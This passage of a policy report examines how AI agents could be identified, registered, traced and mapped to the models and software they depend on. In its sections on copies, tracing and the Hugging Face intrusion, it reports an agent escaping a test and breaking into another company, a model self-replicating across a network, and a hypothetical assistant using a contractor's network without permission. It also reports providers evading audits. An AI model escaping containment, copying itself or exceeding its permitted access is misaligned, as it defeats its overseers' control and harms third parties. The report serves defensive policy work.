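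At first, few companies got an LEI unless they traded derivatives. From January 2018, the EU's MiFID II rules barred investment firms from trading for any client company without one, a policy the industry called "no LEI, no trade". The number of codes had roughly doubled during 2017, to about a million, but many clients were still unprepared, so ESMA allowed a six-month grace period.

By 2025 the database held more than 2.5 million codes, fewer than the number of companies registered in the UK alone. Companies had let more than a third of them lapse, partly because some rules require a client to have a code before its first trade but not to renew it. A lapsed code still identifies the same company, but nobody has recently confirmed the company's address or parent.

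A valid code can also be wrong, and that is harder to detect than the invalid codes in Europe's supplier registers. Suppose the operator of the insurer's repair-estimate tool merges into a competitor. The old code still leaves a remainder of 1, so only a search of the database will show that the company no longer exists. If the insurer instead enters the code of the operator's sister company, the database search won't reveal the error, because that company exists and its record is current. Somebody would have to compare the code with the contract.

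### What an agent identifier would name

An LEI can identify a company on the map, but one company may run many agents. Suppose V, the vendor in the earlier example, sells its refund agent to 200 retailers. One retailer connects the agent to its own order database and payment tool, and runs 40 copies at once on a busy day. An identifier could refer to any of four things.

| What the identifier names | In the example | What it would help somebody find |
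|---|---|---|
| Product | V's refund agent | Every retailer exposed to a fault in the product |
| Deployment | The agent as this retailer has set it up | The tools and suppliers this retailer relies on |
| Running copy | One of the 40 copies | What happened in one bad refund |
| User | The employee who gave the copy its task | Who authorised the refund |

These differences are easy to blur, because people use "the agent" for all of the first three. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give a formal test for telling unique identifiers from partial ones. Take a set of agents, and write a(x) for the value of some attribute a for agent x. The attribute is a unique identifier if it meets two conditions:

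- a(x) exists for every agent x in the set;
- a(x) ≠ a(y) whenever x and y are different agents.

An attribute is a partial identifier if at least one of its values belongs to more than one agent. Ramil and colleagues give the example of two agents built from the same release of a model. Both have the same model hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's parameters, so the hash places them in the same group but cannot be used to distinguish between them.

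Shared hashes are a defect for an investigator, but they are much of what a dependency map needs to show, because agents that share a hash could fail together. A map therefore needs a unique identifier for each node and some partial identifiers, such as the model version, to show what the nodes have in common.

The second condition assumes that someone can already tell one agent from another. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or 18. The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human who answers for it, from "thick" identity, which picks out a lasting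 agent that has its own goals and that the law could reward or punish.

A dependency map mostly doesn't need thick identity. It needs a stable code for each deployment and a company answerable for it. Counting each copy of an agent as a separate dependent would make the map worse, because the retailer would appear as 40 dependents of M1 on a busy day and three on a quiet one.

### Identifiers for running copies

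An investigator needs to know which copy did what. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an identifier for each "instance", which is roughly one chat session with one user. The deployer, the organisation that runs the system, would issue it. One part of the identifier would be the same for every instance of the system and the other would be unique to each, so the retailer's copies might run from V-refund:0001 to V-refund:0040. The identifier would come with links to the system's documentation and past incidents.

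The agent would send its identifier with each request, and the receiving service would check the deployer's digital signature. If the agent began to flood services with malformed requests, the services could block the identifier and notify the deployer, which could shut down that copy of the agent. At present a service can cancel the agent's access token, but that doesn't protect the next service the agent tries.

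A new copy would get its own identifier, with a link to the copy that created it. In one of the paper's scenarios, a scammer's agent starts sub-agents with several deployers and has them make phone calls. The police follow the links back from one call to the original agent and its user. The links are also useful for a map because they record which agent started which, but they would not include the insurer's repair-estimate tool, since the insurer's agent calls the tool but did not create it.

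Users can also avoid leaving links fairly easily. A user can paste the contents of an old session into a new one, or combine two deployers' agents in a program at home, without any deployer seeing the connection. Chan and colleagues left open how people who run their own agents would get identifiers. They recommended limited experiments, mainly with agents that move large sums or contact people, and thought services should still admit agents without identifiers.

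### Registering an answerable person

Someone harmed by an AI agent may have nowhere to send legal papers, whereas someone suing a company can send them to its registered address. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that the law should require a public registration tying each agent to a person or business that answers for it. Anyone who does business with an agent would have a legal duty to check its registration. Cancelling the registration would then work as an off-switch, because no law-abiding firm could deal with the agent. Hadfield thinks private registries can manage relations among their own members but cannot cover outsiders.

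Even when it is clear whom to sue over an agent's actions, that person may not be liable. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and that users are giving agents increasingly general instructions. The register would probably have to be accompanied by new liability rules.

A workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and standards bodies designed a more private version in August 2026. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe it as a kind of licence plate. A third-party registry would record the agent's owner and give the agent a code that means little by itself, and anyone with good reason could ask the registry to trace it. The registry could also list the models the agent uses. Checking would be optional, and the scheme could start without new legislation. Hadfield,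 Hendrycks and Wu say that a registry must cope with agents that split, copy themselves or merge, but they do not explain how.

The workshop's codes are "pairwise", which in existing login systems means that each counterparty sees a different code. This protects privacy but makes dependencies harder to map. If the bank and the insurer both used the same outside agent, their records would show two different codes for it, and only the registry could match them.

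Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would rather attract registrations than compel them, and proposes three tiers. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, set out what each involves:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration adds a record of the agent's function, its responsible deployer, its access to data and its degree of autonomy. In return the deployer gets legal protections.
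- Full registration also requires the deployer to post a bond and adopt a contract for resolving disputes.

Werbach proposes keeping the record on a blockchain, and insurers, courts and counterparties would rely on it. Deployers' main protection is limited liability, which courts could remove from those who abuse it. Blycha and colleagues propose another register that deals with copying more directly. Each copy of an agent gets an entry beneath its parent's, and revoking the parent's authority also revokes the authority of every copy below it.

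A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would have the national standards institute identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and registration and to revoke its authority, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A Delaware proposal would let agents run companies inside a supervised trial. Each company would need one human or corporate member and a log of its activities, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Fortune (2026) reports that officials could suspend a company or revoke its authorisation. The EU already has a database of high-risk AI systems and their providers, but Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside it.

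### Signed credentials

A credential is harder to steal than a registration number, which anybody can copy, because its holder has to prove control of a secret key. In Ramil and colleagues' scheme, the agent's identifier comes from a public key, so no central office has to issue it. A counterparty sends the agent a message, the agent signs it with the matching secret key, and the counterparty checks the signature. The owner also signs a certificate stating what the agent may do and between which dates. Most certificates would expire on their own, and a shared registry would list any that the owner withdrew early.

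If an agent copies itself and the key, the copy passes the check, and two agents then share an identifier that was supposed to be unique. A copy without the key cannot pass.

The owner's key also has to be linked to a real company. GLEIF's verifiable LEI (vLEI), introduced in 2022, can provide that link. GLEIF authorises a small group of issuers, which check who represents a company and give the company a signed digital credential containing its LEI. The company can then have credentials issued to people who act for it, such as its finance director. A counterparty checks the chain of signatures back to GLEIF, and the issuer has to revoke the company's credential if its LEI lapses.

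The standard vLEI roles are for people, but the same chain could extend to agents. The insurer could sign a credential allowing its claims agent to approve payments of up to €5,000 until the end of the month. If the agent handed part of the job to another agent, it could sign a second credential with a lower limit, and a counterparty could trace both credentials back to the insurer. The weak point is that far fewer companies hold a vLEI than an ordinary LEI.

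Arbel and colleagues propose giving credentials more legal force. Under their proposal, people would own companies run by AI, and an act would count as the company's own only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An AI manager could grant narrower permissions to the agents under it.

All these credentials prove who authorised an agent but not what it relies on, so the insurer's agent could present a valid credential while using a repair estimate from M1.

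### Tracing an agent on request

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a method that needs no identifier at all. It relies on the fact that most capable agents call a model on a vendor's servers, and the vendor logs those calls against an account. Suppose an unknown agent is flooding the retailer's support desk with false claims:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, has the retailer put a distinctive reference in its reply. The paper's example is RMA-7T4Q19.
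2. The agent reads the reply and passes the text to its model, so the reference ends up in the vendor's logs.
3. The authorised body sends the vendor the reference and a narrow time window.
4. The vendor finds the matching session and can warn or suspend the account. With the proper legal process, investigators can learn who holds it.

An operator who expects this could rewrite incoming text before the model sees it. The authorised body would then hide the signal in something the agent needs, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing it would make the agent worse at its task. In tests on real agents, plain references identified the session almost every time when the operator was not trying to hide, and the subtler signals still worked when the operator was.

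Copies cause little trouble for this method, because each copy's calls are logged too. But the method fails if the agent runs entirely on its owner's machines, or if the vendor doesn't keep logs and search them honestly. It also identifies only the account that made the calls. If the retailer's refund agent were at fault, the logs at M1's provider would probably lead to V, and V would have to work out which of its 200 customers was responsible.

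Each search finds one account after something has gone wrong, so the method cannot build a map, but it might be a good way to audit one. A regulator could trace a sample of agents and compare the vendors it found with the ones firms had declared.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is a hard case for these proposals. As Chocron and colleagues recount, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. But it had no standard way to tell from the attack traffic that OpenAI was responsible, or to ask OpenAI to intervene. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalous activity in one of its evaluations, and the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

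An identifier for each running copy would have helped only if the agent had kept sending it during the break-in. Hugging Face could refuse all traffic without one, but that would also block people and ordinary software. Registration would have helped even less, because a duty to check it applies when an agent asks to buy something or open an account, and this agent made no such request. A signed credential has the same limitation.

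Tracing comes closest to identifying the agent. Hugging Face could have planted a reference in files the agent was reading and sent that reference to the main model vendors. However, the protocol assumes that the vendor keeps the request secret from the agent's operator. Here OpenAI was both vendor and operator, so it would have been searching its own logs for evidence against itself.

This attribution was also easier than most would be, because OpenAI was looking for the problem and apparently had no wish to stay hidden, whereas a criminal would not have come forward. For accidents like this one, a shared contact point might help more than any identifier. Hugging Face could have reported the attack there and OpenAI the anomaly, so one recipient would have had both reports.

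### Who would bother to register?

The agents that most need an identifier are the least likely to have one. James Broughel criticises one proposal for compulsory registration, asking how anyone can require something of an agent with no owner to hold responsible. The proposal would put the duty on everyone the agent has to deal with, in practice computing providers and payment companies, by making them liable for doing business with an unregistered agent.

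This works only on agents that pay for what they use. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which a freely available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, although the testers had made the machines trivially easy to break into. Such copies would have no registered owner and could run on stolen machines without dealing with a computing provider.

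Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker might attach someone else's genuine identifier to a hostile agent, and that investigators who trusted the identifier too much would accuse an innocent user. They advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

Voluntary registration may also attract the wrong people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. The limited liability in Werbach's scheme could likewise appeal most to deployers who expect to cause damage, which is presumably one reason for requiring a bond. But only the top tier requires the bond, and the legal protections start in the tier below.

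The history of the LEI suggests that compulsion works better than voluntary adoption. Most companies got an LEI when they could no longer trade without one. For agents, the nearest equivalent would be a rule that banks and payment firms refuse large payments from agents with no identifier. The rule would not affect agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but that matters less for a dependency map than for policing, because a map has to cover the agents that firms rely on, and nearly all of those belong to businesses that want to be paid. Some LEI records have lapsed, so the rule should require a current identifier.

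### Anonymity

If every agent's actions could be traced to a named person, an employee could not safely use an agent to report wrongdoing, and a leak could show criminals whose agents were worth attacking. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests leaving the owner's identity with a trusted intermediary, as internet providers hold customers' names and release them for criminal investigations. This hides the name from counterparties, but the intermediary becomes an attractive target for hackers and for governments that want to know who said what. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that people may have to keep proving they are not agents.

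A dependency map can avoid much of this by leaving users out. The company's LEI and a code for the deployment are enough to show that the retailer relies on V and V relies on M1. The retailer can keep the identifiers of individual copies and employees in its own logs, where an investigator with legal authority can ask for them. This doesn't help a self-employed accountant who runs an agent under her own name, because a code for her business also identifies her.

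## How can a record say which model version and settings an agent used?

To find everyone exposed to a faulty update, a supervisor needs to know which model snapshot, meaning one fixed version of the model, each agent was using and when. Codes for companies and deployments can show that V's refund agent relies on M1, but M1 is a product name, and its provider can change the model it refers to at any time. The codes therefore cannot show whether the agent was using the version from before or after the update that made M1 misread decimal commas.

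### What can change behind a name

OpenAI offers developers a model called chat-latest, which is whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company updated the snapshot behind this name on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An agent that called chat-latest from the start of June to the end of November would have run on at least five snapshots under one name. OpenAI recommends other models for business use, and customers cannot lock in a particular snapshot of this one. OpenAI's reference page, *Chat Latest*, lists the versions that customers can lock in, and the only entry is chat-latest itself.

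Other changes happen from one request to the next. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, chooses a provider for each request by price, speed and reliability, according to its *Provider Routing*. With its *Model Fallbacks*, a customer can also list back-up models for when the first is down, is over its usage limit or refuses to answer.

Anthropic screens requests to its Claude Fable models for dangerous topics. Its own apps automatically rerun a blocked request on an Opus model and label the answer, but businesses that connect their own software have to set this up themselves. The screening covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a stranger's document could change which model an agent runs on. The switch can also be easy to miss. Some outside testers of Claude Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done which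 task, because Anthropic's programming agent noted each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

A provider can also serve a compressed copy of the model, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. The copy is cheaper to run and may give slightly different answers. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists other cost-saving changes that a customer can't see, such as skipping some of the model's layers, shortening the input or reusing an old answer to a similar question.

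The firm then adds its own instructions, tools and memory, and may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's examples. Firms control these changes, but some let vendor updates go straight into production. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, about a quarter of the 48 firms that answered the question said they always or usually do this for their most important AI systems. With so few responses, the figure is a weak guide to the whole industry. Firms that work this way may have no record of the day the model changed.

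### Fingerprints, fixed names and moving names

If a model is open-weight, anyone with the file can compute its hash, a short code that depends on every character in the file. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into a code that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. Changing one of a model's billions of parameters also produces a very different code, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

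Suppose M1 is open-weight and V runs three downloaded copies of the faulty version for different retailers:

| Copy | Model hash starts with | Instructions | Misreads decimal commas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9f3a | Pay refunds under €50 automatically | Yes |
| B | 9f3a | Send every refund to a person | Yes |
| C (compressed) | d270 | Pay refunds under €50 automatically | Probably |

The matching hashes prove that A and B use the same model file, although A pays out money and B never does. A search for 9f3a would miss C, which probably has the same flaw. Different hashes are therefore poor evidence that two agents are independent. The record for a compressed or fine-tuned model needs a "based on" field with the original model's hash or name. The field would also settle what a bank should report after adjusting M1 for its own use.

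A hash also identifies a file, but the agent may have used a different one to answer the customer. Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier identity scheme for this. The scheme stores the hash as a fixed entry that an outside issuer vouches for, and does not check the running model.

Customers of a hosted model never receive its file, so they have to rely on the provider's name for the model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each full model name refers to one fixed snapshot and that any update gets a new name. But someone filling in a register could not tell from a name alone whether it always refers to the same snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-6 does, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the latest dated snapshot.

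One snapshot can also have several names. Anthropic sells the same version of its Haiku model as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on its own API, as claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud, and under a longer name on Amazon's service. A dependency map needs a table that matches the different names for each snapshot.

If an agent uses a model name that the provider can point to a new version, the customer can record only the name and the time, and must ask the provider which version the name pointed to then. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked when gpt-4o had started pointing to its August 2024 snapshot. One reply listed what each name currently pointed to but gave no dates.

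### The smallest useful record

A supervisor dealing with a faulty update will want to know who was running this version on this day. Four fields from whoever deploys the agent or tool would be enough, if the provider also publishes a history of its names:

- the code for the deployment, which leads to the answerable company's LEI;
- the exact model name the deployment calls, and which company serves it;
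- the time it started calling that name;
- the time it stopped.

Each entry in the provider's history likewise lists a name, the snapshot it pointed to, and a start and end time. A deployment was running snapshot *v* at time *t* if, at *t*, it was calling a name that pointed to *v*. A firm that runs an open-weight model itself records the hash instead of the name and needs no history from a provider.

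Suppose M1's provider releases the faulty snapshot, M1-b, under the name M1 on 3 March and moves the name back to the old snapshot on 6 March. The repair-estimate tool buys M1 through a cloud company, which makes the same changes on 4 and 7 March. V calls snapshots by their fixed names. It switches to M1-b on 5 March, after testing that fails to catch the fault, and switches back on 6 March.

| Deployment | Name it called | Ran on M1-b | Firm affected |
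|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's agent | M1 | 3–6 March | Bank |
| Repair-estimate tool | The cloud company's name for M1 | 4–7 March | Insurer |
| V's refund agent | M1-b | 5–6 March | Retailer |

The search for midday on 4 March returns the bank's agent and the repair-estimate tool. If the retailer was also refusing valid refunds that day, the cause was something else. The supervisor can also see that the insurer needs a warning on the evening of 6 March, when M1's provider would consider the matter closed.

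The bank's record has no entry for March because its agent called the model by the same name throughout. The provider's history supplies the missing entry in a few lines, so thousands of customers don't each have to find out the same dates. The insurer doesn't run M1, so it appears on the map only if the map also includes the insurer's link to the tool.

This record would miss a fault outside the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both worse at understanding images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. The model names stayed the same. If an insurer's agent had assessed photos of dented cars on the 24th and again on the 26th, the four fields would show no difference. Anthropic likewise warns that changes to its request routing, safety filters and sampling logic can slightly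 alter how a fixed snapshot behaves.

The provider's history therefore needs dated entries for faults and fixes in the surrounding software. OpenAI's entry gives the date of the fix but not the date the fault began, and a supervisor would need both.

A fifth field could identify the firm's own settings by a configuration number. The firm would change the number whenever it edited the instructions, the permitted tools, the model settings or the list of back-up models, but would keep the contents of the configuration in-house. If the bank's number had not changed since January, a fault that appeared in March probably came from a supplier. Memory can change with every task, so the configuration should state only whether memory is on and where the firm stores it.

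A firm that uses back-up models also needs to log which model produced each answer, because start and end dates can't describe a switch that lasts for one request. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how its testing tool, Inspect, already records which model produced each output when Anthropic's service switches between models.

### Checking the declared version

*Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the model names in hosted services are claims without cryptographic evidence behind them. To check a name, an auditor has to compare many answers statistically, because the same model often answers a repeated request differently. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, cites a test in which a model with random sampling turned off still gave 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts.

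*Model Equality Testing* (2024) established this approach. It compared the wording of answers from 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's own model files, and 11 services differed. However, providers often add hidden instructions, which change the wording without changing the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran five small models with three different added instructions each. The 2024 test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and a successor from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) did so in 8.

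Wang and colleagues' own test ignores wording and looks at which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well. Suppose the genuine M1, offered three calendar tools, picks them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while the model under test picks them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time. The test adds up the squared differences:

(0.6 − 0.2)² + (0.3 − 0.7)² + (0.1 − 0.1)² = 0.32

To see whether 0.32 could be due to chance, the auditor pools both sets of choices, splits them at random into two groups 1,000 times and recalculates the figure each time. If 0.32 is larger than 95% of the results, the two models probably differ. The full test uses each of 20 such sets of tools 50 times and costs less than a dollar.

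Two other recent methods also rely on short answers or narrow behaviour. *KBF* (2026) tests a model at the edge of its knowledge, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses single-token answers, where a token is a word or part of one.

| Test | Differences caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Equality Testing* | 77.4% (median over a range of distortions) | 10 of 15 with added instructions |
| Wang and colleagues | 630 of 630 | 0 of 36; 1 of 15 with added instructions |
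| *KBF* | 155 of 155 | 0 of 16 |
| *One Token Is Enough* | 92.7% | 7.3% |

These figures come from different models and different kinds of change, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The 2024 test also caught all 630 of Wang and colleagues' swaps, so the improvement is fewer false alarms. The evidence for that is only 15 cases, all with small models.

Parikh used a simpler method that asks a model everyday questions such as "Name a bird" and compares its one-word answers with those of 94 known models. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time, though added instructions lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Parikh then audited 96 live services on OpenRouter for a total of $7.20 and found that 92 matched the model they advertised.

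One of the four exceptions was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Its responses identified the model as Gemma, and it charged for exactly the number of tokens Gemma would use. The provider insisted that it was running Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. On the day of the audit, this service received four out of ten Maverick requests that left the choice of provider to OpenRouter. A firm could have truthfully reported that it requested Maverick while some of its work ran on Gemma.

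Another exception, Kimi K2.5, was probably the right model with its reasoning setting turned off, which made it answer like its predecessor. Parikh could not resolve the other two exceptions.

A dishonest provider can evade these tests by swapping the model on only some requests. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with a cheaper version, the test detected the swap when it affected 70% of requests but not when it affected 60%. A provider that recognised the test questions could also send only those to the real model.

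An auditor can also try to find out when a model changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. A regulator could compare dates like these with providers' published histories. However, the method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, and OpenAI does not release those for GPT-6 Astra.

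Nobody outside the developer has a reference copy of a closed model. An auditor can compare a reseller's service with the developer's, or the developer's current answers with its past ones, but neither comparison proves that the developer is serving the snapshot it named. Proving that would require the provider's cooperation. In *FlashProve-Next*, the provider commits in advance to a model, number format, set of hidden instructions and sampling rule, and then proves that an answer came from them. Such proofs can be slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes an earlier system that took up to 15 minutes per proof for fairly small models. At that rate, proving every model call in an agent's task could take 25 hours if the task used a hundred calls.

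## Have software bills of materials worked, and what would an AI version add?

Developers build most programs largely from parts that other people wrote. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists those parts in a form that other programs can read. An AI version might let the operator of the insurer's repair-estimate tool declare the tool's model once for all its customers. Ordinary SBOMs have existed long enough to judge, and since 2021 two emergencies have occurred in which a good list should have saved a lot of work.

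### What the list contains

The US Commerce Department set out the basic fields in July 2021. For each component, a list should give the supplier, the name, the version, some other unique identifier and what the component belongs to. It should also say who wrote the list and when. Suppose the insurer uses an ordinary program called ClaimDesk to store its files. Part of ClaimDesk's SBOM that December might have looked like this:

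| Component | Supplier | Version | Identifier | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDesk | ClaimDesk Ltd | 4.2 | CD-4.2 | – |
| PDF Writer | A small software firm | 3.1 | PW-3.1 | ClaimDesk |
| log4j-core | Apache Software Foundation | 2.14.1 | pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 | PDF Writer |

When a security notice announces a flaw in log4j-core up to version 2.14.1, the insurer can find out whether it is affected:

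1. It searches all its stored SBOMs for log4j-core and finds the last row.
2. It compares the version with the notice. Version 2.14.1 has the flaw.
3. It follows the last column upwards, from PDF Writer to ClaimDesk.
4. It asks ClaimDesk's vendor for a repaired version.

The search takes minutes if the insurer holds a list for every program it runs and the lists cover enough layers of dependencies. A match doesn't prove that the insurer is in danger, because ClaimDesk might never use the faulty part of the library. If it doesn't, the vendor can say so in a separate statement.

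### Log4j

Log4j is a free software library that records what a program is doing. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba reported that anyone who got a certain kind of text into that record could make a server using Log4j run code of their choosing. Sometimes typing the text into a login box was enough. The flaw became public before the Apache Software Foundation, which supports the project, released a fix on 10 December. Within days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

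The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an inquiry for the US government, explains why the Log4j library was so hard to find. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages, whose users often didn't know it was there, and common scanning methods could miss it. The volunteers who maintained Log4j had no list of users to warn, which is normal for free software.

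Google's open-source team counted about 35,000 affected packages in the main public collection of Java software. In more than 80% of them, Log4j was at least two levels down the chain of dependencies, and often five. ClaimDesk's vendor could have checked every library it had chosen itself without finding Log4j.

One US government department told the board that it spent 33,000 hours on Log4j, or about 16 people working for a year. That figure covers its whole response, including repairs, so we can't tell from it how much time a component list would have saved. Some of the work was repetitive, because researchers kept finding more flaws and Apache had released its fourth fix by the end of December. A firm with a searchable list could have rerun the same search for each new flaw.

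The board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported using one to find Log4j. The board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of software that could read the lists automatically. This is weak evidence against the idea of SBOMs, since few firms had usable ones in 2021. The board also found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j, so a good inventory helped, even if it wasn't an SBOM.

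Other organisations had to rely on a public list of affected products that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, opened on 13 December, after the attacks had started. The list, which vendors and researchers filled in, was a small dependency map.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs much of the web. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a server. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted, but firms had to find out where they ran PHP before they could judge their own risk.

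cl0qsearch (2026), in *We Thought We Had No PHP. We Were Wrong*, describes how a small search-engine company went about it. Staff first looked at the company's public websites, which showed no sign of PHP. When they checked the machines themselves, they found it running on both. One of the two held the database and the team chat. This is one firm's story, in a post that also advertises its search index, but it isn't hard to believe.

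An SBOM for the company's own program might not have helped it find PHP2Shell. *An Analysis of SBOMs in the PHP Ecosystem* (Hartung, 2025) compared four tools that generate SBOMs for PHP projects. One is a plug-in for Composer, which tracks the libraries a PHP project requires. PHP2Shell was in PHP itself, the program that runs the project, so a firm needed a list of everything installed on each machine to find it.

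*Black October 2026*, published by Anchore, which sells SBOM software, argues that scanners miss components developers never declared and that SBOMs solve this problem. This is true if somebody makes the SBOM by examining the finished system, but an SBOM copied from the developers' declarations will have the same gaps.

Version numbers were also misleading. The PHP project fixed its 8.3 series in version 8.3.36, but sonic0002 (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell* that a fully patched Ubuntu server still reports version 8.3.6, because Ubuntu added the fix to its older copy without changing that number. Staff relying on a list with only the basic version number would have tried to repair a server that was already safe.

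The US government had been promoting SBOMs for five years when CISA warned of attempts to exploit a PHP bug. CISA still had to urge organisations to work out which of their systems ran PHP (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*). It gave civilian agencies until that Thursday to install the fixes, although it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. There is little public evidence that component lists made much difference.

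### What the law requires

The American push for SBOMs began on 12 May 2021, when President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that called for suppliers to give government buyers an SBOM for each product. A weaker memorandum from the White House budget office in September 2022 required suppliers to declare that they followed secure practices, but let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well. A second memorandum in 2023 extended the deadlines.

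The budget office withdrew both memoranda in January 2026, saying they were burdensome and put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies can still require SBOMs in their contracts. The US experience is a poor test of what a mandate can do, because the general policy never required every federal supplier to provide an SBOM.

Medical devices are a better test. Since March 2023, US law has required the maker of a new internet-capable device that contains software to include an SBOM when it applies for approval. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began refusing incomplete applications that October. Manufacturers now have to produce the list before they can sell the device, much as many companies had to get an LEI before they could trade. But the requirement doesn't ensure that a hospital will search the list three years later.

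The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers far more products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively using, and from 11 December 2027 they must also draw up an SBOM. Patchstack, a website security company, warns that many open-source projects lack the tools and procedures to meet these requirements.

The SBOM must cover "at the very least" a product's top-level dependencies. If ClaimDesk's vendor listed only those, its SBOM would include PDF Writer but not Log4j. By Google's count, SBOMs limited to top-level dependencies would have missed Log4j in more than four out of five affected packages. An investigator could still find Log4j if PDF Writer had its own SBOM and the two were linked. The manufacturer doesn't have to give its SBOM to customers, but national authorities can ask for it.

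A less noticed provision, closer to what a map of AI agents would need, lets national authorities collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to study how far the EU depends on particular components. They may share the results with their counterparts only in anonymous, combined form. Those results could show that half the products in a category rely on one library, but not which firms to warn. The act mostly doesn't cover services that run entirely on somebody else's servers, such as the repair-estimate tool.

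### Are the lists any good?

Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation*, ran four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools produced different lists for the same project, and all four left out dependencies. The researchers could also hide a package from the tools by writing a project's files in an unusual way. A supervisor comparing two vendors' SBOMs might therefore mistake a difference between tools for a difference between products.

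There is less evidence on whether buyers read the lists. Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed 65 more for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*. They found that most third-party components came without an SBOM and that tools for using SBOMs were immature. The study is small and predates the European deadlines, but its findings fit what the Log4j inquiry heard.

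### The G7's list for AI

On 12 May 2026, five years to the day after Biden's order, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published what it calls the minimum elements of an "SBOM for AI". These come on top of the ordinary SBOM, since an AI system is also software. There are 50 of them, in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: who wrote it, when and with what tool |
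| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its parts and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash and training |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Where the data came from and how sensitive it is |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certificates and known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measures of security and day-to-day reliability |

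Several elements describe links between pieces of software. The dependency relationship element records that one piece of software includes another or largely derives from it. It can also record a fix added to an older version, which might have prevented some of the confusion over PHP. The system components element lists the models, databases and other software inside the system. A model's description can identify the earlier model it was fine-tuned from.

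For agents, the most useful element is "system data flow". It can cover the outside services the system calls, the protocols agents use to communicate, and connections to the web. The insurer could use it to declare the repair-estimate tool, which Europe's supplier registers would include only if there was a contract.

However, the entry can be a link, a reference or a description in the firm's own words. One insurer might write "external pricing service" and another might give the same tool's technical address, and a computer would have trouble matching the two. The guidance also calls for naming the system's producer but doesn't specify using an LEI to identify it. American swaps reporting had the same weakness at first.

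The group handles missing information better than the registers do. It says the person compiling the list should mark a value as unknown if the model's producer gives no version, or if they can't get the file needed to compute a hash. A supervisor can count these unknowns and follow up on them, which they can't do with the registers' dummy codes.

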